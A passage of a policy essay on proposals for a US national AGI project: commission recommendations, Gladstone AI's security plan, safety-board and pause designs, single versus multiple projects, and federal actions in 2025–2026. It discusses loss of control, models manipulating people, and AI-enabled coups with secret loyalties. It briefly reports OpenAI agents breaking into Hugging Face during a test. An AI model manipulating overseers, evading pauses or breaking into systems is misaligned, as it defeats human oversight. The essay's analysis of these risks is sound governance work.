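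AI companies had their own reasons to want such a program, since the commission's plan would have sent federal money to AI, cloud and data center companies and given their orders priority. Lovely noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told a Washington think tank the week before that the United States faced a "compute gap". There is no proof that lobbying produced the recommendation.

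If the commissioners did borrow from Aschenbrenner, they kept the race with China and the government money but dropped the secure facilities, the international coalition and the pause for safety, which are the parts that came from his time at OpenAI and his worries about alignment. Someone who had only heard a summary of his essay might have left out the same parts, so the omissions don't settle whether the commissioners borrowed from him.

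### Manhattan or Apollo

Lovely repeated a remark from X that it was telling the commission hadn't called for an "Apollo Project". Like the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program was huge, urgent and expensive, and it relied on private contractors. But a civilian agency ran Apollo, and its televised moon landing in 1969 brought the United States prestige. The Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build the atomic bomb, which the United States used on two cities. A government that compares its AI program to the bomb gives other countries a reason to prepare for an attack.

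Apollo would also have been the better example of a race, because the Soviet Union was trying to land cosmonauts on the moon, though it denied this for two decades. The commission, which had little evidence about its rival, instead chose the Manhattan Project, even though Germany turned out not to be racing.

The comparison to the Manhattan Project may still be apt if AGI would bring a decisive military advantage. Secrecy and military control might then be essential, and comparing AGI to a moon landing would make it sound safer than it is. This reasoning fits Aschenbrenner's proposal well but not the commission's, which asks for contracts and priority orders without the secrecy or military command that made the Manhattan Project unusual.

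The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, because everyone watching the first successful test in July 1945 knew that the bomb worked. An AGI program might not have one, since AI systems improve unevenly. A model may outperform mathematicians while failing at office work that a new employee could manage. Officials might disagree for years about whether they had won, which would give them a reason to keep racing.

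The nuclear comparison has nevertheless won out over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, Rebecca Gibbons wrote in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the national security publication War on the Rocks in September 2026. She cited the commission's recommendation as an example and argued that analysts had paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who gives the orders, what safety means in each field, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself.

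Gibbons finds the comparison useful for considering who gives the orders. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, and members of Congress have introduced bills to change this for a first strike. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. But a missile kills within about half an hour of a launch order, whereas any damage from a released model comes later, through many people who misuse it in ways its developer didn't choose. No nuclear state has ever done anything comparable to releasing a powerful, adaptable technology to the public.

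This comparison supports Dwarkesh Patel's objection to putting a president in charge of superintelligence. A project under the executive branch could give the president the same sole authority over AGI, and the commission proposed no check to prevent it.

Other writers have drawn different lessons from the same history. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the bomb to talent and steady research funding, and argues that China is now better at providing both. If that is right, the United States might gain more from funding universities and admitting foreign scientists than from a DX rating. An opinion piece in Common Dreams emphasizes that the project continued after the German threat had largely passed and that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent, and concludes that there should be no second Manhattan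 Project. The history supports each of these readings to some extent, so the comparison can't show whether an AGI project is a good idea.

### What became of the recommendation

The commission seems to have dropped the idea within a year. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes no AGI program among its public proposals on innovation and advanced technology. One proposal on technology competition with China is classified and could include a version of the idea.

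On AI, the commissioners wanted tracking technology in advanced chips and tougher export rules. They also proposed that American companies stop selling chips above a certain performance level to China and instead rent out access to them through the cloud, with checks on who the customers were. Renting would have let the US government monitor Chinese customers' use of the chips and cut them off. But it would also have given China a legal way to use advanced American chips, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that China was racing toward a decisive weapon.

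The commission's 2025 list included proposals more specific than its AGI recommendation. For quantum computing, it set a deadline of 2030, named three uses to concentrate on and proposed a new institute to develop the software. It also wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its best work. The commission had based its AGI recommendation on a similar presumption without saying so. It also proposed a government-owned drone factory run by a contractor, the arrangement used for the Manhattan Project's plants.

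The commission published its latest report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, on 18 November 2026. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, who had voted for the 2024 report, were now chair and vice chair. The report's AI chapter is about China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission recommended independent security reviews before anyone could use Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales didn't use up manufacturing capacity America needed. Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations mentions no AGI program.

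Kuiken's own priorities had also shifted by August 2026, when he told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网. He worried that China was collecting data from factories and robots that American companies could not get from the internet. He had led the delegation to China the month before and complained of a cold reception. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy, so Chinese executives would take a risk and gain little by speaking frankly to its members. The commission's hawkish recommendations may therefore have made it harder for its members to find out what Chinese companies are trying to build.

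Helberg joined the Trump administration, where he became the architect of Pax Silica, a coalition of countries meant to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. By July 2026, he was explaining in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) why the United States could keep its lead.

Congress never created the program. The closest it came was the December 2025 defense act, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee has a mandate to study the technology and recommend policy, but not to build anything.

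Lawmakers have since concentrated on China's open models. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, a joint report by two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecom company Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after the House Intelligence Committee warned about it in 2012, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The chairmen's first recommendation is to build an American open model cheap enough for those businesses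 to switch to.

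## Designs for a single national project, and the case for several

The commission did not say which agency should run its AGI program, where the work would take place or who could stop it. Other authors have since worked on those details, and some doubt there should be a single project.

### Gladstone AI's plan for a secure project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who founded Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks. Their *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) leaves open whether the government should launch a project. They think any decision to launch one will come suddenly, and they want to have solved the practical problems by then.

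They spent 12 months on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, former special forces and intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators. They also visited dozens of congressional offices to learn what politicians would accept.

Almost all the interviewees are anonymous, and the authors blacked out many passages, so outsiders can check few of the findings. People who have spent their careers on espionage may also overestimate how common it is, and employees who complain about security are not a random sample. The interviews are good evidence that the labs had particular weaknesses, but weaker evidence of how common those weaknesses were.

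One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model weights and copy them unnoticed. He said managers had left both unfixed for months. Other researchers thought security had improved over the past year but still could not stop a determined government. Some labs discouraged staff from talking to officials. Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence may at times know more than the US government does about progress at American companies.

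A former defense official told them that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs. They advise planning as if China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have, and say the United States has no real lead until it secures them. That assumption is cautious, but it fits poorly with later measurements of the American lead. If Chinese labs had known everything in early 2025, only their shortage of chips should have held them back, yet in 2026 they were still about six months behind. Either the theft was incomplete or chips explain most of the gap, and in both cases the United States has a lead to protect.

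Harris and Harris want the project to vet its staff far more closely than any lab does, checking their travel and where their relatives live, and then to monitor them continuously. They worry most about researchers with family in China, including some American citizens, because the Chinese government could threaten their relatives. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad, and that many were Chinese citizens. Strict vetting could therefore keep some of the best people out of the project. To limit this loss, they suggest a faster clearance process and wider use of a program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners.

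Vetting for people whom a foreign government could threaten might also miss those who would spy because of their political beliefs. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked on the Manhattan Project, offered their help to Soviet intelligence for that reason.

The work would take place in new data centers far from cities. Several teams had reached the preliminary conclusion that existing buildings could not be made secure enough. Researchers would also have to move to guarded sites. Some would refuse, but Harris and Harris believe many see superintelligence as a calling and would put up with a lot to avoid being left out. Construction and supply chains take years, so a government that waited until superintelligence was obviously close would have to use insecure sites.

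The government could keep the project's methods and results secret, but not the project itself. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officers to energy experts, agreed that a rival would notice how much power it used. Splitting the work among distant campuses would not help, because spies could target the links between them. The project's managers would therefore have to protect a site that their rival knew about from the start. Harris and Harris expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project, and they want the United States to delay China's work in turn.

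The plan would have the Department of Energy supervise the project and leave daily management to the companies, partly because many government officials doubted that the government could manage it well. Money is another reason to involve companies. The large cloud providers expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Private investors would pay for making AI more capable and share the profits from any models the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

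Harris and Harris want major decisions, such as starting a training run likely to produce new weapons capabilities, to require approval from several leaders with separate responsibility for strategy, security and control of the AI. An official with technical expertise would report directly to the project's leaders on the risk of losing control. Overseers would talk to researchers without going through managers, and nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone.

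The authors borrow some of this from the rules for launching nuclear weapons. But they leave the hardest questions open, including how many people must approve a decision and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power has compromised. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could gain more power than any leader in history.

Harris and Harris's plan also has to reconcile speed with the option of stopping. They want to be able to halt if control looks too difficult, yet they say the United States must stay well ahead of China. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10% to 80%. Harris and Harris are optimistic that the project could control its systems well enough, but their main reason is that talented people are working on it.

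### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse gives much more attention to stopping. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and used their ideas to design seven safety features for a project under direct government control. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed or how much they agreed, so the list is better evidence of what a careful designer would include than of an expert consensus. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development.

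| Feature | How it would work | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report on a schedule, after large increases in computing power, and when dangerous abilities appear | Leaders learn of a threat too late |
| Pause protocols | Any employee can briefly stop a training run, but longer pauses need senior approval | Work continues because junior staff cannot stop it |
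| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or block major training runs and internal uses of AI | Leaders take technical risks they don't understand |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team inspects safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Managers overlook or play down risks |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the development teams track rivals and plan for crises | The project races a rival that isn't close, or mishandles a confrontation |
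| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | Countries want to stop but cannot trust one another |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they speed up the work | Development outruns human supervision |

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a rule for slowing down, which Aschenbrenner's plan lacked. At several checkpoints, including before training starts and before staff use a new model for research, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The work would stop unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue. The burden of proof would therefore be on those who want to continue.

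She based the emergency pause partly on Toyota's practice of letting any worker pull a cord to stop the production line. An employee who stopped a training run might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours. The person who carries out the order to stop would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

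Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a convincing safety case for much more capable models by the time the project could train them. She therefore expects pauses, and accepts that her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improved. She would limit the speed of research even if AI did most of it, because making research 30 times faster might require people to do at least 30 times as much reviewing.

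All this depends on the board having a veto. The scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 had no vote, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board binding authority. Her closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members set binding rules for reactors. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, years before his term ended. A president who could dismiss members of an AGI board in the same way could probably get around its veto.

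Her study does not cover the concentration of power, although one of her crisis plans deals with a group inside the project trying to seize control. The response might be an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Neither would help much if the president, who commands the military, belonged to the group.

### Whether one project would be easier to stop

A national project might also make it easier to stop AI development altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025) make this point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, even though they oppose such a project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

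In "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction", Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe a scenario called the US National Project, in which the US government races to build AI far smarter than human experts and tries to control AI development worldwide. They include it because they think the government is likely to try something similar. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, stop dangerous AI from spreading, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep its AI systems under control, use them to gain a decisive military advantage, and prevent a power grab at home.

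If the project had an independent 90% chance of clearing each of these seven hurdles, it would have a 48% chance of clearing them all. With an 80% chance at each, that would fall to 21%. These numbers are invented, and the chances aren't really independent, because a long lead or a competent government would help with several of the hurdles. But the example shows how a plan can look promising at every step and still probably fail.

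Barnett and Scher compare the national project scenario with lightly regulated private development and rate the risk of losing control as high in both. They think a national project would greatly reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists, but would raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgments, so they are more useful for understanding the tradeoff Barnett and Scher see than for deciding whether it is worth making.

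A national project would make a later halt easier because officials would have fewer developers to coordinate. The project's staff could also turn to designing technology to enforce a halt in other countries. Export controls and better security would also help with enforcement by keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

This works only if the people in charge want to stop, and Futerman's warning about the politics of slowing down applies here. A merger would also leave no independent American lab whose researchers could confirm that a system was dangerous. Centralizing therefore makes a halt easier to carry out but may make it harder to decide on. The government could also stop several companies without merging them, for example by refusing them licenses to train larger models. Barnett and Scher would rather build the legal and technical means for a global halt directly.

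### The case for several projects

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. In what they call a rough research note, they tentatively conclude that centralizing Western AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also say that no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

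They agree that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but think the reduction might be small. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to improve their reputations, and may win customers by being more reliable.

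The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' chips could speed up American work and lengthen the American lead. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the work, and China might respond by merging its own labs. Hadshar and Davidson also share Futerman's worry that a project founded to beat China would be hard to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them. It would also be a more attractive target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it sooner and with greater effort. If it became large enough, it could have more weak points than several small projects, because every extra employee or building gives a spy another way in.

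Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to do more to keep AI from weaker groups than from China. A terrorist group might be unable to get past the better defenses, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to. They think the government could protect several companies if it chose to. Harris and Harris found much evidence suggesting this would be difficult, though they too want the government to start securing the existing labs whether or not it launches a project.

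The strongest argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, so the public gets access to something close to the best AI. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. It would also have no rivals with the expertise to expose misconduct, and it would work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could. Hadshar and Davidson fear a coup, but they also think a merger would leave fewer people with a say in the future even if nobody broke the law.

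*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might seize power in its own country once AI can replace the soldiers and officials that coups now depend on. The plotters might make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most dangerous abilities for their own use. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, all of whom a national project would bring together. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that projects share their best systems with several parties and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers.

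A well-designed monopoly could adopt some of these protections. Congress might order it to let other companies sell its models, or forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But competing firms share their technology because they need the income, while a monopoly would share it only while somebody enforced the rule. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is the most developed answer among these proposals, but it would judge whether systems were technically safe and would have no authority over how officials used them.

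Hadshar and Davidson don't accept that a merger is inevitable either. Rising costs will push some developers out, but more than one could remain. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the models earned $250 billion, two companies could split the market and each still make a profit. Regulators could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

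Some designs fall between one project and several. The government might let a single project do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then require it to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. This would end the race to train larger models while leaving the public a choice of suppliers. Alternatively, several companies could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores a third possibility, a project shared among countries so that no single president would have full control. Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than whether the chosen arrangement, single or multiple, is done well or badly.

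### One project or three: a worked example

If five people at each project can give its most capable AI any order they like, then three projects would put fifteen people in a position to misuse such an AI, compared with five under a single project. Several projects are more dangerous by this simple count, so the argument for them depends on what happens after someone attempts misuse.

Suppose each group of five has a 2% chance of trying to seize power, and would succeed if nobody outside its project stopped it. With one project, the chance of a successful coup is 2%, because nobody else has a comparable AI. With three, the chance that some group tries is about 6%, but the two other projects might expose or block the plot. If each has a chance *d* of doing so, independently of the other, the chance of a successful coup is about

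6% × (1 − *d*)².

| Chance that each rival stops the plot (*d*) | Successful coup, one project | Successful coup, three projects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 42% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 2% | 0.5% |

Three projects are safer than one only if each rival has a better than 42% chance of stopping the plot. Better oversight of the single project would raise that threshold. If the approvals that Harris and Harris propose stopped half of all plots inside a national project, and the companies had nothing similar, the threshold would be about 59%.

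How well rivals could do this depends on who is plotting. If a chief executive were planning a coup, competitors would have strong reason to expose it. A president could pressure all three companies at once, so all three might fail as a safeguard. But the president would have to win over or replace three sets of managers instead of one, and any of them might go public. Barnett and Scher are less hopeful, and call the overall effect of several projects on the distribution of power unclear. They expect advanced AI to produce enormous inequality even with several developers, and point out that someone seeking power could still use extortion.

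Rivals offer little protection against some kinds of misuse. An employee who uses AI to help make a biological weapon doesn't need to control the country afterward, and rivals might learn of it only after people fell ill. In such cases, fifteen people with unrestricted access are probably more dangerous than five.

Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos model shows both effects on a small scale. In April 2026 the company gave the model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. By June it had released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. A monopoly would have had less commercial reason to share so soon. But the forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that as rivals develop similar abilities, fewer people will be needed to cause serious political disruption.

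More projects also mean more chances to build an AI that nobody can control, as some of the essay's readers objected. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one project would do so would rise from 5% with one project to about 14% with three. That increase is far larger than any reduction in the table. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. But competition could also make each of them less careful.

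### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement among these authors is about facts, most importantly the chance of losing control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and they admit a higher figure could change their conclusion. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon. They care much less about the number of American projects than about whether anyone builds superintelligence at all.

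Hadshar and Davidson also disagree with Harris and Harris about how much a national project would change China's behavior. Hadshar and Davidson think an American merger would make China move faster and try harder to steal the weights. Harris and Harris also expect China to speed up and try to disrupt the project, but they think this is arguably happening anyway, and they doubt that China could pursue superintelligence much harder than it already does. They based that doubt partly on a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced in January 2025. But the evidence since then points mostly to an effort to use AI widely and depend less on foreign technology, so China could still pursue superintelligence much harder in response to a national project.

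Better evidence could settle some of this debate. Independent experts could test whether three companies can protect their model weights as well as one guarded site could, and intelligence agencies could watch how China responds to each step the US government takes.

Evidence would not settle how to weigh one disaster against another. Hadshar and Davidson ask whether people should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. They find the choice very hard, partly because they value a future that many different people can shape. Harris and Harris find it easier, since they consider a superintelligence controlled by Xi Jinping the worst outcome even for someone mainly concerned about the concentration of power, and they want the project to serve the American people.

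That judgment also depends on the factual claim that an American project would keep its checks and balances. Someone who shared all their values but doubted that claim could reasonably prefer three companies. Barnett and Scher would reject both arrangements. They would give up the benefits of more advanced AI for decades, if necessary, to make human extinction less likely.

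## Federal action from 2025 to 2026 compared with the forecast

While outside experts were working out how a national AGI project might operate, the Trump administration launched an AI program and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The administration also bought models from several AI companies, threatened one of them and discussed owning part of them all. Aschenbrenner expects The Project to begin in 2027 or 2028, so it's too early to tell whether he is right, but these actions show how the federal government has behaved as AI has started to alarm people.

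### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

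The Department of Energy, which traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, runs the mission. Its main task is to build a computing platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments. Scientists will use the platform to train models for particular fields, such as fusion or biotechnology, and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

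The Genesis Mission does not aim to build AGI. Trump's order calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development", but it never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its instructions are about using AI in science. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Scientists might manage that with specialized tools and no AGI.

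On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Trump said the new term was more accurate and that AI might sometimes be "too super", Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

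The Department of Energy therefore now describes the Genesis Mission as an effort to harness super intelligence, but the work has not changed. One team is applying AI to the design and licensing of nuclear plants, and another wants to simulate a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. A reader who doesn't know about the order might mistake the mission for the project Aschenbrenner predicted.

The mission's budget is also far too small for a race to AGI. Trump's order provided no money and made much of the work depend on congressional funding. Most of the money comes from the department's regular budget, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian research and $115 million for the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum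 technology that would support the mission. That is about 1.5% of the $80 billion a year that an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale would have cost in 2020.

Some of the money may be coming from funds for other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

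The mission's main call for research proposals offered $293 million in March 2026 and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Its partners committed more, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing over the first year. The first 24 organizations to sign up as partners included Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia, according to Executive Gov.

By October 2026 the department had chosen 297 projects at 369 institutions and brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge. After several delays, it showed the platform to an audience in Washington on 22 July, and some people were disappointed that the demonstration was a recorded video, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). It is too early to know whether American science is becoming more productive as a result.

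The video also showed a researcher picking a model from a menu and starting work without waiting for a purchasing office. Companies train the leading models and the government gives scientists access to them, whereas Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would control the training.

The Genesis Mission could still make a national AGI project easier to start. It gives the Department of Energy working agreements with AI companies, a system for vetting outside users and experience in linking computers at secure sites. Gladstone AI's founders wanted the same department to supervise their project. But to turn the mission into The Project, a president would need far more money and a way to make the leading companies work together.

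### Contracts, threats and early access

Four months before the Genesis order, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which promised the world's largest and best collection of scientific data for AI (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). The Genesis Mission is partly an attempt to deliver that collection. The plan also called for less regulation and faster permits for data centers. It proposed agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to private computing power in a national emergency, whereas the commission had wanted AI suppliers to put government orders first at all times.

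In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, and treats the growth of defense contracting as a partial success for the forecast. Aschenbrenner did compare The Project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, but the Pentagon decides what a bomber must do before Boeing builds it. These contracts mostly gave the Pentagon versions of models that the companies had developed for general use.

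The government came closest to compulsion in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to override Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It didn't carry out the threat. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made a deal to supply classified networks.

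The journalist Kevin Roose worried that this was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization, according to Futurism. It was one in the sense that officials claimed the right to decide how the military uses a private company's model. But they pushed a leading lab away, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to absorb it. They could do this because other companies had comparable models. The dispute was about whether a company or the president should set limits on the government's power, including its power over Americans, and had little to do with China or with losing control of AI.

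Soon afterward, Altman said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, but he didn't think nationalization was very likely on the current trajectory, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The government has also gained early access to new models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI looks for national security risks, such as hacking ability. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that led to a broader framework for reviewing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed it at the White House on 4 August, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook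 private* (2026).

Companies can choose whether to take part in the White House's AI model evaluations, and the White House does not plan to publish the details of the framework (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to advanced AI (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much control the government has gained. The review may have no force, or officials may be able to delay a release just by telling a company that depends on federal contracts that they are worried.

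The timing of the August meeting offers a test of Aschenbrenner's idea that a frightening demonstration would help convince Washington to start The Project. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The White House met the companies within weeks, but to discuss a voluntary framework it had been preparing since before the break-in. At the end of September, technology executives signed a pact to regulate themselves, which Deadline called "morally binding" in a headline quoted by Political Wire. The break-in did not push the government toward a takeover, though a more harmful incident might produce a stronger response.

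### The 2026 argument over nationalization

In June 2026 politicians began arguing about who should own AI companies. Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and use the proceeds to create a public wealth fund. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders and told him he supported the principle but not the 50% figure, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026).

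Trump liked the idea too. He spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, and said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on some economic questions, according to CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In July Altman suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). There is no public sign that the government had taken a stake in any leading AI lab by December.

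A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits but little say over what a company trains. A 50% stake could give it much more control, depending on the voting rights, but would be hard to obtain without the companies' consent because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

People who favored public ownership mostly wanted to share AI's wealth or limit the power of the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made a left-wing case for it in October, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman attacks a bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model's release if it might kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He thinks those thresholds are far too high. Aschenbrenner also compared superintelligence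 to a weapon of mass destruction, but he worried mainly about China getting it.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors turn them down. They write that both companies began as alternatives to reckless corporate AI and then gave in to the same commercial pressures. Under their proposal, the government would buy the companies when they were weak, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to step in because they have become too powerful.

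The same two writers, Schneier and Sanders, had opposed Senator Sanders's plan in June. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they argue that companies would give up shares because they expected to get more back in favorable policies. A government that profits from AI companies has a reason to protect them. They prefer taxing the companies' energy use and building public AI. Their objection also applies to safety, since a long pause would reduce the value of the government's shares.

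Much of the opposition came from the right. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, called the senator's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that American companies became leaders because they answered to customers rather than the government. The free-market think tank CEI warned that if Washington were the companies' regulator, customer and shareholder at once, nobody could tell public decisions from private ones. CEI feared an AI "aligned with political power" more than an AI beyond human control.

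Michael Bloomberg, who ran for president as a Democrat in 2020, also disliked Trump's plan and said it would make George Orwell blush (Roytburg, 2026, *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*).

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, opposed nationalization but thought it was becoming likely. In June he said he had been warning other technology executives about it for six months, and that its supporters had momentum. He expected a backlash if companies took people's office jobs while refusing to cooperate with the military. Fortune (2026) reported more than 142,000 layoffs at technology companies in the first months of 2026, and said that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% from its 2024 peak. Some companies blamed AI for their layoffs, but Karp suspected they did so partly to raise their share prices.

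Most of these arguments were about jobs, profits and who holds power inside the United States, and had little to do with China. The government may therefore take over, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but for different reasons, which would affect what kind of project followed. A government that took over to share profits would not need to move researchers to a guarded site, and would gain nothing by merging companies whose competition kept prices down. It might not slow development for safety either, because its wealth fund would depend on growth.

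In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks the seizure Aschenbrenner imagines is unlikely in most democracies. He argues that nationalization usually begins with public stakes, subsidies, government contracts and export controls. By that standard, the United States has already begun nationalizing AI. But the government has combined contracts, subsidies and export controls in the aircraft industry for generations without taking it over, so these measures don't show that a takeover will follow.

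### Scoring Aschenbrenner's predictions

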